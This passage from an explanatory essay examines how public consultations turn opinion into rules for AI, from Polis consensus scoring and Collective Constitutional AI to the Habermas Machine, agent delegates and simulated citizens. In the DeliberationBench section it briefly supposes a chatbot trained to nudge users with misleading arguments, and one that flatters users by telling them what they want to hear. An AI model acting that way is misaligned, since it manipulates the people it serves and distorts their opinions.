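But a company can have its briefing checked for balance and publish the answers without giving the public a say in which questions the forum covers or committing to act on the results. People whom AI glasses might record without their consent also have an interest in the rules, and they can't protect themselves by not buying a pair. A company could go further by letting an outside body choose some of the questions. It could also say in advance which decision depends on the answers, as President Moon did.

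## How do other consultations turn public opinion into rules for AI?

Meta's forums produced tables of percentages, and the company's staff had to decide what rule, if any, should follow. In October 2023, the month of Meta's forum on chatbots, Anthropic (the developer of Claude) published an experiment that turned public opinion into rules more directly. About a thousand Americans proposed principles and voted on them through Polis, an online tool that Taiwan and other countries have used to consult the public on policy. A formula then ranked the principles, and Anthropic trained a language model on the highest-ranked ones.

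### Polis and its consensus score

Polis participants submit short statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They cannot reply to a statement except by writing another one. As *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains, the software records each person's vote on each statement and groups people who voted similarly.

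Organisers can then rank the statements by "group-aware consensus". They estimate the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiply the shares together. Suppose there are two groups, one twice as large as the other:

| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone agrees | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put free speech first | 90% | 20% | 67% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
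| Admit mistakes promptly | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |

Free speech would rank ahead if votes were simply counted, but it ranks well behind on the consensus score because most of the smaller group doesn't accept it. Statements score highly when they appeal across groups, so a large bloc can't impose its favourites on a small one.

It does this by giving every group equal weight, so each member of a small group has more influence than each member of a large one. The score also treats a pass like a disagreement and ignores how strongly people feel.

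A statement's score also depends on how people vote on other statements. Take 100 people in two groups of 50, and a statement that 60 of them support. If each group contains 30 supporters, the score is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If one group contains 50 supporters and the other contains 10, the score is 1 × 0.2 = 0.20. Each person may have voted the same way on this statement in both cases but been grouped differently because of votes on other statements. Arrow's independence condition rules out this dependence. The dependence also gives opponents of a statement a reason to vote alike on other statements, so that the software groups them together.

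A statement's score also depends on the number of groups. A statement that 80% of every group supports scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, explains that Polis always divides participants into two to five groups, so it splits even a population that largely agrees. The study's recalculated number of groups matched Polis's in 70 of the 112 conversations where the two could be compared.

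### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic was already using a method called Constitutional AI, in which an AI model, instead of a human rater, chooses the better of two answers according to a written principle. The list of principles is the constitution, and Anthropic's staff had compiled it from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, got members of the public to write one instead. The organisers still had a good deal to decide:

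| Stage | What the public did | What the organisers decided |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 1,002 American adults took part. | They matched the sample to the population by age, gender, income and region, and left out people who had never heard of generative AI. |
| Proposals | Participants submitted 1,127 statements. | They wrote 21 examples to start with, and removed or reworded submissions until 275 statements remained. |
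| Voting | Participants cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. | They required up to 30 votes from each person before that person could add a statement. |
| Selection | No further role | They took the statements with the highest consensus scores until they had 95 distinct ideas. |
| Wording | No further role | They merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions to a model. |

Some of these decisions were nearly clerical, such as changing "AI should be respectful" to "Choose the response that is most respectful". Others were more substantive. The organisers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. Some AI agents can now send emails, so whether they should report illegal activity has become a practical question.

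Huang and colleagues set the limit of 95 ideas because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95, and they wanted one of similar length so that their training method would work. The limit produced a cut-off score of 0.723. Since Polis had found two groups, at least 72% of each had to agree with a statement for it to be included. This was much stricter than requiring a simple majority, though *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Even if everyone in the larger group agreed with a statement, 28% of the smaller group, or about a tenth of all participants, could keep it out by not agreeing.

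Because the threshold is above two thirds, no three selected principles can contradict one another if each participant's own votes were consistent. This is approximate, because each person voted on only about one statement in seven. But so high a threshold tends to exclude contested questions, the ones on which a developer most needs guidance.

Principles that are consistent on paper can still conflict in practice, as when an honest answer would be unkind. Participants never voted on which principle should come first. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model, and say that resolving them will need much more human input.

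They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The models compared as follows:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
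|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 ± 9 points | 8 ± 9 points |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0 ± 9 points | 22 ± 9 points |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |

The harmlessness gap was only just statistically significant, and a 22-point gap on this scale means raters would prefer the higher-scoring model about 53% of the time. The clearest difference was in bias, which fell most for disability, as one would expect from the public's principles. The two models also handled some questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it wasn't, while the other refused to answer.

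These results show that a developer can use a publicly written constitution without making a model less capable. They are weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted, because Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether a model follows its constitution.

In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Its current constitution is a long document about Claude's values and character. According to LawAI, a legal research organisation, employees of AI companies write most of such documents, with some outside consultation. Anthropic does not seem to have given a public vote any formal part in writing or approving its current constitution.

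### OpenAI's Model Spec

In May 2023, OpenAI announced grants for outside teams to design methods for "democratic inputs to AI", and it later funded 10 teams out of nearly 1,000 applicants. According to OpenAI's *Collective Alignment*, the teams worked on problems such as how to recruit people on both sides of the digital divide and how to get one coherent result from many viewpoints. OODAloop, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI then set up its own team to build public input into its products. By February 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company was running pilot studies with about 1,000 people.

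OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, with the opinions of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of whom were in the United States. Without reading the Spec, participants ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects and gave their reasons. A language model then ranked the same answers according to its interpretation of the Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

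OpenAI tried two methods to turn these disagreements into rules. In one, a language model proposed new wording for the Spec and kept the changes that made the Spec's rankings agree more often with participants' rankings. This method implicitly uses an aggregation rule, although OpenAI doesn't name one. If agreement means putting pairs of answers in the same order, the ideal wording for a single request would produce the ranking that contradicts the fewest of participants' pairwise preferences. Voting theorists call this way of choosing a ranking Kemeny's rule, which always puts a Condorcet winner first when there is one. In practice, the same wording has to cover many requests, and the result depends on how the language model interprets it.

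In the other method, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a language model checked whether participants' written reasons supported those changes. This method followed no formula, but it caught things the automated method missed, such as participants' concern that a chatbot should notice indirect signs of suicidal intent.

Either way, the proposals then went to an internal review, which considered safety policy, practical limits and products already in development as well as public opinion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the project, lists these outcomes:

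| What participants favoured | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Political content for a general audience | It clarified that the Spec allows this whatever the politician, party or campaign, unless the content manipulates people by exploiting their characteristics. |
| Political content tailored to particular people | It declined, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. |
| Erotica for consenting adults | It deferred the change until it had done more work on safeguards, although the idea fitted its own earlier intentions. |

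OpenAI had a reasonable case for refusing tailored political content. Participants judged one answer at a time, and an answer that looks harmless alone may be dangerous if a campaign can generate ten million versions of it. But nobody put this argument to the participants. They might have changed their minds, or they might have explained why it didn't persuade them. OpenAI also acknowledges as a limitation that it didn't ask them whether they approved of the final wording.

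The same participants had rated criteria for a good answer to each request, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned about 15,000 of these criteria into a way of scoring models' answers. In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 also has a weight of 10, because nobody else saw it to rate it. If half the raters give a criterion 8 and half give it −8, its weight is zero, the same as if everyone had rated it zero.

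A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each request. Hitzig and colleagues say this version often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants. They tested both versions on new answers, and each put about three quarters of the pairs in the same order as the crowd. They determined the crowd's order with a Borda count, which averages each answer's position in people's rankings.

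OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company now changes the document. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a group of staff from several departments approves the final version. OpenAI says public feedback has led to many changes, but the public has no vote on them.

### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project has since moved from writing a constitution for one model to asking people around the world about AI every two months. Its *How the World Lives with AI* covers the first seven rounds of these Global Dialogues, in which more than 6,000 people from 70 countries took part. An eighth round, in 2026, was about how to share the wealth that AI creates. It had 1,041 participants in 64 countries, according to the project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*. That is an average of 16 per country, enough for a rough picture of world opinion but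 not of opinion in most of the countries.

Some of the findings are close to norms. For example, 81% of participants considered AI a valuable educational tool for children, but 87% feared that children would become emotionally dependent on it, and 73% wanted active measures to discourage attachment. Participants were more relaxed about adults' use of AI. More than half thought AI companions were acceptable for lonely people, and 17% thought the same of AI romantic partners.

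The project has no aggregation rule for turning these percentages into instructions for a model. Its research director, Zarinah Agnew, instead describes using them to test how well language models predict the answers of particular groups in different cultures. Such a test could expose a model that misrepresents, say, older Kenyans. But a model can accurately predict that most people want chatbots to discourage children's attachment and still encourage that attachment. To turn predictions into norms, a developer would have to decide that the model should act on them, and choose whose opinion it should follow when countries disagree.

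### A citizens' panel in Belgium

Belgium convened a small citizens' assembly on AI while it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024. The presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) explains that the organisers sent 16,200 invitations to randomly selected addresses. They chose 60 of the 1,170 people who responded, balancing the group by age, region, language, education and other characteristics, but deliberately including extra young people. They paid each participant €320.

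The panel met for three weekends between February and April. Participants tried out 15 applications of AI, questioned experts, chose the subjects they wanted to explore and discussed them in small groups. They then drafted nine messages, which included these requests:

- AI should help workers without replacing them, and a tax on robots might pay for retraining.
- Everyone in Europe should have a right of access to AI.
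- Labels on AI-generated works should name the artists whose work the AI drew on.
- The EU should prevent a few companies from monopolising AI.
- People should keep human contact and human oversight of AI systems.

On the last day, participants voted on whether to include each message in the report. Nearly all of them approved every one. These were yes-or-no votes on separate messages, so they couldn't produce a cycle, but they also couldn't show which of two competing policies the panel preferred.

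Near-unanimity was easier to reach because the organisers had asked for a broad vision instead of detailed recommendations. The message on the economy, for instance, includes the question of whether Europe's economic model is viable or needs an alternative. People who disagree about the answer can still agree to ask the question. More specific text drew objections. One participant disliked making polluters pay for AI's environmental costs, since it was hard to say whether the polluter was the developer or the user.

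Participants answered a questionnaire before and after the panel. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, while their trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8. Yet their message on work warns of unemployment, lost pay and threats to many professions. The two are compatible, because people can list risks that they think society will manage. But a minister who read only the message might have thought the panel was far more worried than it was.

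The official response was warm but unspecific. In a speech published on the Czech financial website Kurzy.cz, the European Commission's vice-president for democracy congratulated the participants and said they had proved "that deliberation with citizens works". Missions Publiques, the consultancy that helped run the event, says in *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* that the results would help inform the Commission's AI strategy for its next term. There seems to be no point-by-point reply to the nine messages.

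The timing limited what the panel could change, because EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, two months before the first weekend. In the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's press release about the report, *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, the organisers acknowledged that some distance remained between citizens' concerns and the Act.

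Petit and Oleart (2026) observed all three weekends and argue in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that the panel made policies that suited large technology companies appear to have public support. They point out that the questions presupposed the development of AI and that most of the experts stressed its benefits. The panel's complaint about monopolies doesn't fit this account well, because the panel described the power of companies such as OpenAI as a possible danger to democracy. Their point that no decision depended on the panel's work is harder to dispute.

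Later EU panels have much the same status. About 150 citizens from all 27 member states gave the Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, after discussing topics that included AI. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that the Commission said the recommendations would "inform" its work.

### Comparison with Deliberative Polls

These consultations differ from Deliberative Polls, and from each other, at almost every step:

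| Method | Who takes part | What they learn | Discussion | How opinions become a result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative Poll | Usually 200 to 500 people, from a random sample | Balanced briefing and opposing experts | Small groups with a moderator | Confidential ratings, with no rule for combining them | Usually advice |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 Americans | Short instructions | None | Consensus score with a cut-off | One experimental model |
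| OpenAI's 2025 survey | About 1,000 people who read English, in 19 countries | Only the sample answers | None | Search for wording that fits people's rankings, then internal review | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Global Dialogues | About 1,000 people a round, in more than 60 countries | Varies with the questions | Online, with AI assistance | Percentages | Published data and tests for models |
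| Belgian panel | 60 people, from a random mailing | Demonstrations and experts | Three weekends in small groups | Joint text, then a vote on each message | Advice |

None of these groups is a true random sample. The Belgian organisers made unusual efforts to include people with less education and money, but a panel of 60 can only roughly match the population. The online surveys are larger and reach more countries, but they exclude some of the people AI will affect. OpenAI's survey left out people who can't read English, and the American experiment left out those who knew nothing about generative AI. A Deliberative Poll could have included both groups by providing translation and a briefing.

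Learning affects the rules a consultation produces. In Meta's 2023 forum, many Americans who had wanted a chatbot to identify itself as a bot in every response dropped the idea over the weekend. A vote on Polis would have recorded only their first opinion. Participants in the American experiment may have had good reasons for each vote, but none had to defend it to somebody who disagreed. The consensus score counts considered judgements and first reactions in the same way.

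Polis has an advantage in aggregation because anyone with the votes can recalculate the consensus scores and see why one statement succeeded and another failed. Huang and colleagues published their data and code, so critics can test what would have happened with a different cut-off. OpenAI released its survey data too, but nobody can reproduce its internal review from that data, because the reviewers also weighed considerations the data doesn't include. A Deliberative Poll falls between the two, since its percentages are public but a sponsor can choose which of them to act on.

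The methods that involve the most discussion have had the weakest connection to any AI system. The Belgian participants talked for three weekends, and the result was a speech. The Americans who used Polis didn't talk to each other at all, but a model was trained on their principles. This is partly because it is easier to train a model on a list of short statements than on a vision of society. Participants in a Deliberative Poll could produce such a list by voting on draft principles after their discussions, using a formula and a cut-off that the organisers had announced beforehand. They would still need to say which principle should prevail when two conflict, and no consultation on AI described here has asked the public to settle that.

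## Can language models run, scale or replace public deliberation?

Good discussion takes time, so consultations that include a lot of it tend to be small or slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of kidney transplants in the United States. Public consultations there led to a new allocation system that patients and doctors widely praised, but the process took 20 years.

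A language model could serve as a mediator, writing statements that a group might agree on; as a representative, taking part for someone who is absent; or as a substitute, simulating the public so that nobody has to take part. The evidence is strongest for mediation. Stanford's platform already automates a simpler job, managing the queue of speakers.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published in 2024. It works like this:

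1. Up to five people each write a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes a batch of candidate statements, perhaps 32, that try to express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts from each person's paragraph how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to produce a shortlist.
5. People rank the shortlisted statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
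6. The models use the criticisms to produce revised statements. People rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. The third and fourth steps simulate an election, so people don't have to read 32 similar paragraphs. When the developers tested the parts of the system separately, this election, which draws on social choice theory, contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed.

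The voting rule is the Schulze method, which picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. If there is a cycle, it compares chains of majorities. Suppose nine people prefer statement A to B by 7 to 2, B to C by 6 to 3, and C to A by 5 to 4. A chain's strength is the size of its smallest majority, so the chain from A through B to C has a strength of 6. That is more than C's direct majority of 5 over A, and A wins. Under the Borda count, adding near-copies of a statement can change the outcome for its rivals. The Schulze method prevents this if everyone ranks the copies next to each other, which is useful because language models produce many near-copies.

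Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports on experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, who preferred an AI mediator's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time. Disagreement fell in groups that used the AI mediator but not in groups that talked without a mediator. The results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the country's demographics.

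A 56% preference for the machine over human mediators is a modest lead. Its larger advantage is speed, since it takes seconds and they took minutes. Its first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers rather than simply siding with the majority, and its revisions gave minorities somewhat more weight.

These experiments tested whether people liked a statement, which is only part of deliberation. Participants never spoke to one another. They could learn new facts and arguments from the statements, but they had little chance to feel connected to the rest of the group, which Dryzek and List also described as an effect of deliberation. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) reports that Michael Henry Tessler, one of the developers, called the approach "minimally deliberative" and said that opinions on deeply entrenched issues had hardly moved.

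The process could also be unfair to people who write in non-standard English, because language models may be worse at predicting their preferences. Tessler and colleagues compare this to giving some voters a confusing ballot. The harm is limited because people vote on the final statements themselves, but a wrong prediction can keep a good statement off the shortlist.

### From five people to a thousand

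Human mediators can handle five people, so the machine would be most useful in much larger groups. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine the statements from each group of ten tables, then combine the ten results. Residents could check the statements at each level, which would be easier than checking a single summary of 1,000 opinions.

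A known danger of combining opinions in stages is that a minority can decide the result. If a bare majority decided at every level, 216 people out of 1,000 could determine the outcome: six at each of six tables in each of six clusters. The machine looks for common ground instead of following bare majorities, and assigning people to tables at random would make such a lopsided arrangement very unlikely. But a view held by a few people at every table could still disappear in the first round, even though hundreds of residents share it.

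Large groups may also end up with bland statements. Everyone can endorse "chatbots should treat users with respect", but it gives a developer almost no guidance. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's deeper objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation. According to Volpe, Habermas saw consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion and didn't think discussion should be designed to produce it.

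One remedy is to have the machine write down what the group disagrees about as well as what it agrees on. Such a statement could set the agenda for a vote. It would also come closer to the meta-consensus that Dryzek and Niemeyer recommend, in which opponents accept each other's values as legitimate.

### Several statements instead of one

If a group is deeply divided, a set of conflicting statements may describe its views better than any single one. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for producing such a set. People describe their opinions in their own words. A language model then predicts how highly each person would rate any statement, and writes new statements to suit particular groups.

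Suppose five statements represent 100 people, with each statement assigned to 20 of them. Fish and colleagues require the method to meet a standard they call balanced justified representation. The method fails this standard if there is a group of 20 or more people who would all rate some possible statement at, say, 5 or higher, but who were each assigned a statement they rate below 5.

The method chooses one statement at a time. The model writes a statement that makes the 20th-highest rating as high as possible. The 20 people who rate it highest are then represented, and the process repeats with the remaining 80.

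To see why this works, suppose the method ignored a group of 20. When it assigned a statement to the first of them, all 20 were still available, so the model could have written the statement they would all have rated at 5 or higher. At least 20 people must therefore have rated whatever it wrote instead at 5 or higher. The first member was among the 20 people assigned to that statement, so that person got a statement they rated at least 5, which contradicts the assumption that the method ignored the whole group.

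This guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, whereas a voting rule chooses only among the options on the ballot. But it assumes that the model makes no mistakes and can read everyone's opinions at once. Fish and colleagues proved that if the model could read the opinions of only 16 of the 100 people at a time, no method could guarantee fair representation for every possible set of preferences. If preferences have enough structure, random samples are sufficient, and the samples don't need to grow with the population. Restricting preferences to single-peaked ones similarly avoids the impossibility in Arrow's theorem.

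In a trial on abortion policy, the method turned the opinions of 100 Americans into five statements, which a new sample of 100 people then judged. Fish and colleagues matched these people to the statements in equal groups. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. This is an impressive result on a subject where a single consensus statement would probably have had little content.

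In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) extended the method to imperfect models. If a model's predictions can be wrong by one point on the rating scale, the guarantee weakens by two points. If its statements attract only half the support of the best possible ones, a group must be twice as large to be sure of representation. The new version also limits the total length of the statements and gives larger groups more of it, because two statements of equal length would misrepresent a group in which nine people hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite.

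This version did better than four simpler methods on three sets of drug reviews and a collection of residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. But a language model, not the reviewers or residents, judged how well the statements represented them. On one set of reviews, this version scored 3.39 out of 6 and a method that didn't use the reviews scored 3.15, a difference that could be due to chance.

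Boehmer and colleagues also mention a trial of the original method that produced five statements of Americans' views on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. A developer could learn more from these than from one vague consensus statement. But if some of the five conflict, the developer still has to choose between them or let each user choose.

### Agents that speak for absent people

Mediation still requires people to read, write and return for the next round. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users, which removes most of this work. An agent interviews its user and saves what it learns. It then joins discussions on its own, writes an opinion for the user, may propose a group statement, and ranks the statements that other agents have proposed. The site combines the rankings with the Schulze method to pick a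 winning statement. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and the site then recalculates the result.

By the time of the study, 159 agents had produced 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, while opinions that followed an interview on the specific topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 independently written opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer user profiles did not write more distinctive opinions.

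The comparison is rough, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and the people interviewed may have had more distinctive views. Still, it suggests that agents often gave the language model's usual answer when the user's opinion was unknown. Counting each of those answers as a separate person's opinion would exaggerate public support for the result.

Users can correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may not have checked what their agents wrote, even though the site emails them weekly about something their agent has done. Rational ignorance would predict that few people check, since someone with one agent among thousands has little reason to.

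Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of turning the agents' opinions into a statement. The website's own method produced the statements that best represented the agents, while a single request for a specific statement produced those a policymaker could most easily act on. Language models also judged these statements, so the results show what the agents would probably have accepted, not what their users would have.

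### Simulated citizens

*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) mentions proposals to simulate citizens' assemblies without human participants and use the results to align powerful AI systems with human values. Simulation would be far cheaper than convening people, but it would make sense only if the simulated citizens thought, and changed their minds, roughly as real ones do.

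*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models. It first put eight policy questions to 640 fictional Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and compared their answers with those of real Koreans in national surveys. With the main model, GPT-6-sol, the simulated and real answers differed by an average of 29 percentage points within each demographic group. When real groups differed from one another, the simulated groups differed in the same direction in only 49 of 110 comparisons, about what chance would produce.

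Jang and colleagues then put the simulated citizens into groups of six, three on each side of a question, for three rounds of discussion. Between 35% and 50% of them switched sides. The participants gave reasons, replied to one another and considered both sides, so the transcripts looked like good deliberation.

But when Jang and colleagues reran the same groups without letting the agents see one another's contributions, the groups ended with nearly the same positions in five of the six models. Most of the change in those models therefore didn't depend on what other participants said. Transcripts are a poor guide to whether participants influenced one another, since discussions in which nobody changed sides scored about as well on most measures of quality as those in which somebody did.

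Real people might also change their minds just by thinking about a subject for a weekend, but the New Haven experiment and the small effect of briefings alone suggest that deliberation itself has some effect. That evidence is imperfect, but the simulations did much worse on a similar test.

The last test used South Korea's 2017 poll on the Shin-Kori reactors. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the survey records of real respondents, including their age, occupation and party. These are the shares who favoured finishing the reactors, among those who chose a side:

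| | First survey | After reading the arguments | After discussion | Without seeing others' contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real participants | 57% | 59% | 59% | not tested |
| GPT-6-luna | 70% | 63% | 45% | 48% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89% | 61% | 43% | 49% |
| Range across all six models | 29–89% | 34–63% | 31–49% | 28–49% |

Every model's simulation ended with a majority for stopping construction, the opposite of the real result. A government that had relied on the simulation would have received the wrong advice. But the models reported the real result correctly when Jang and colleagues asked them for it directly.

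The real discussion lasted three days and included experts and moderators, so the simulation was a much simpler version of it. The profiles contained only five facts about each person, and more detailed profiles might work better. But the agents also gave an argument less weight when it was labeled as coming from a fellow participant than when it had no label, which is a drawback in a simulated discussion.

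Jang and colleagues see more promise in using simulations to find arguments. The number of distinct reasons their agents gave nearly doubled during the discussion. Organisers of a Deliberative Poll could run a simulated debate to look for arguments or policy options missing from their briefing, then have people with opposing views check the results. This use would not depend on the simulation predicting public opinion. The simulation could still miss arguments that ordinary people would make, and Jang and colleagues had no way to measure this.

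### Judging chatbots by Deliberative Polls

Chatbots also influence public opinion outside organised consultations. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging this influence by whether it resembles the effect of a Deliberative Poll. The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls, including the Dallas weekend and Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots. They then had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six chatbots. Three quarters discussed some of these proposals, and the rest discussed travel.

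The conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of the participants who had them said their views had changed. Proposals that had gained support in the Deliberative Polls also tended to gain it after these conversations, while the conversations about travel showed no such pattern. The six chatbots had similar effects.

However, the chatbots did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. In the original polls, the gap between them shrank by 0.31 points on the 0 to 10 scale, averaged across the proposals. After the chatbot conversations it was 0.03 points wider, effectively no change. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more than a political opponent would, though they didn't test this.

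They call their standard procedural because people can accept it without agreeing on which opinions are right. But the standard measures only the procedure's results. The case for trusting a Deliberative Poll is that participants hear balanced arguments and answer to people who disagree with them. A chatbot can move opinion in the same direction without providing either. For example, a chatbot would score well if a company trained it on the published results of past polls and had it use misleading arguments to nudge users towards those results.

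The polls are also an uncertain standard. Their results may depend on how the organisers framed the briefing, and most of the changes in Dallas had faded ten months later. A chatbot's answers might also differ from a poll's results because the chatbot has newer or better information. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems and say that developers shouldn't train models to match the benchmark. The benchmark is more useful as a warning sign. If a company's chatbot consistently moved people away from what they concluded in deliberation, and towards opinions that suited the company, that would be a good reason to investigate.

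### Who would take part?

AI could give more people a say only if they agreed to use it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany. Each read descriptions of six tasks in a deliberation, such as summarising arguments or checking facts. Three of the tasks, chosen at random, were described as done by AI and the other three as done by people.

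When AI did the task, respondents were less willing to join the deliberation, by 0.30 points (about 0.15 standard deviations), and expected it to be worse, by 0.29 points (about 0.22 standard deviations). They particularly disliked having AI summarise and organise arguments, which is close to what the Habermas Machine does. They minded AI fact-checking much less.

The effects are small, and people were reacting to descriptions of systems they had never tried. Most participants in the Habermas Machine experiments liked the process, so trying such a system might reduce people's reluctance. But they have to decide whether to attend before they can try it.

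People who worried about AI's risks were also more reluctant than people who thought AI was good for society, who showed little or no reluctance. This matters most when an AI system runs a consultation on norms for AI, because the people who most distrust such systems are more likely to stay away, and the result will make the public look more comfortable with AI than it is. Balancing the sample by age and education wouldn't correct this. Organisers could ask people about their attitudes to AI when recruiting them and balance the sample on the answers, or offer a human moderator to anyone who wants one.

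### Can a model find out what people want?

Revel and Pénigaud doubt that a public will already exists for a system to find. They argue that people form preferences partly in response to the situation in which they decide, including the question, the options and what they learn about others' views. They mention Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise*, in which a computer interviews a single voter and then decides who should run the country. In their view, even a computer that perfectly predicted everyone's answers would miss something, because people would have had no chance to reconsider them.

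Not every result is arbitrary, just as not every election result is arbitrary despite Riker's argument about voting rules. If people endorse a statement however an organiser frames the question, that is good evidence about what they think. Revel and Pénigaud accept this, and would use AI summaries to help a public understand itself, but not to make binding decisions.

Tessler and colleagues present the case for wider use using Fishkin's trilemma, which says that it is hard for a consultation to include everyone, treat people equally and have them deliberate properly all at once. Deliberative Polls give up including everyone. If software could mediate thousands of small groups at once, many more people could take part, and Lafont's complaint about those who didn't take part would be somewhat weaker.

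This is a good argument for AI mediators, because their users still write their own opinions, read other people's and vote on the result. It is much weaker for agents that act alone. An agent can record that a user opposes facial recognition, but it can't determine whether that user would change their mind after meeting someone whose missing child the police had found with it, which is what deliberation is supposed to discover. Even ten thousand agents add little to the number of people who have had a say if their users never check them.

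Researchers could test how much this matters at the next Deliberative Poll. Before the event, an agent could interview each participant and predict their answers at the start and end. If it predicted only the initial answers well, it would be useful as a cheaper opinion poll but not as a replacement for the deliberation. If it also predicted the final answers well, the case for delegating would be stronger, though the people it represented would still not have heard the arguments.
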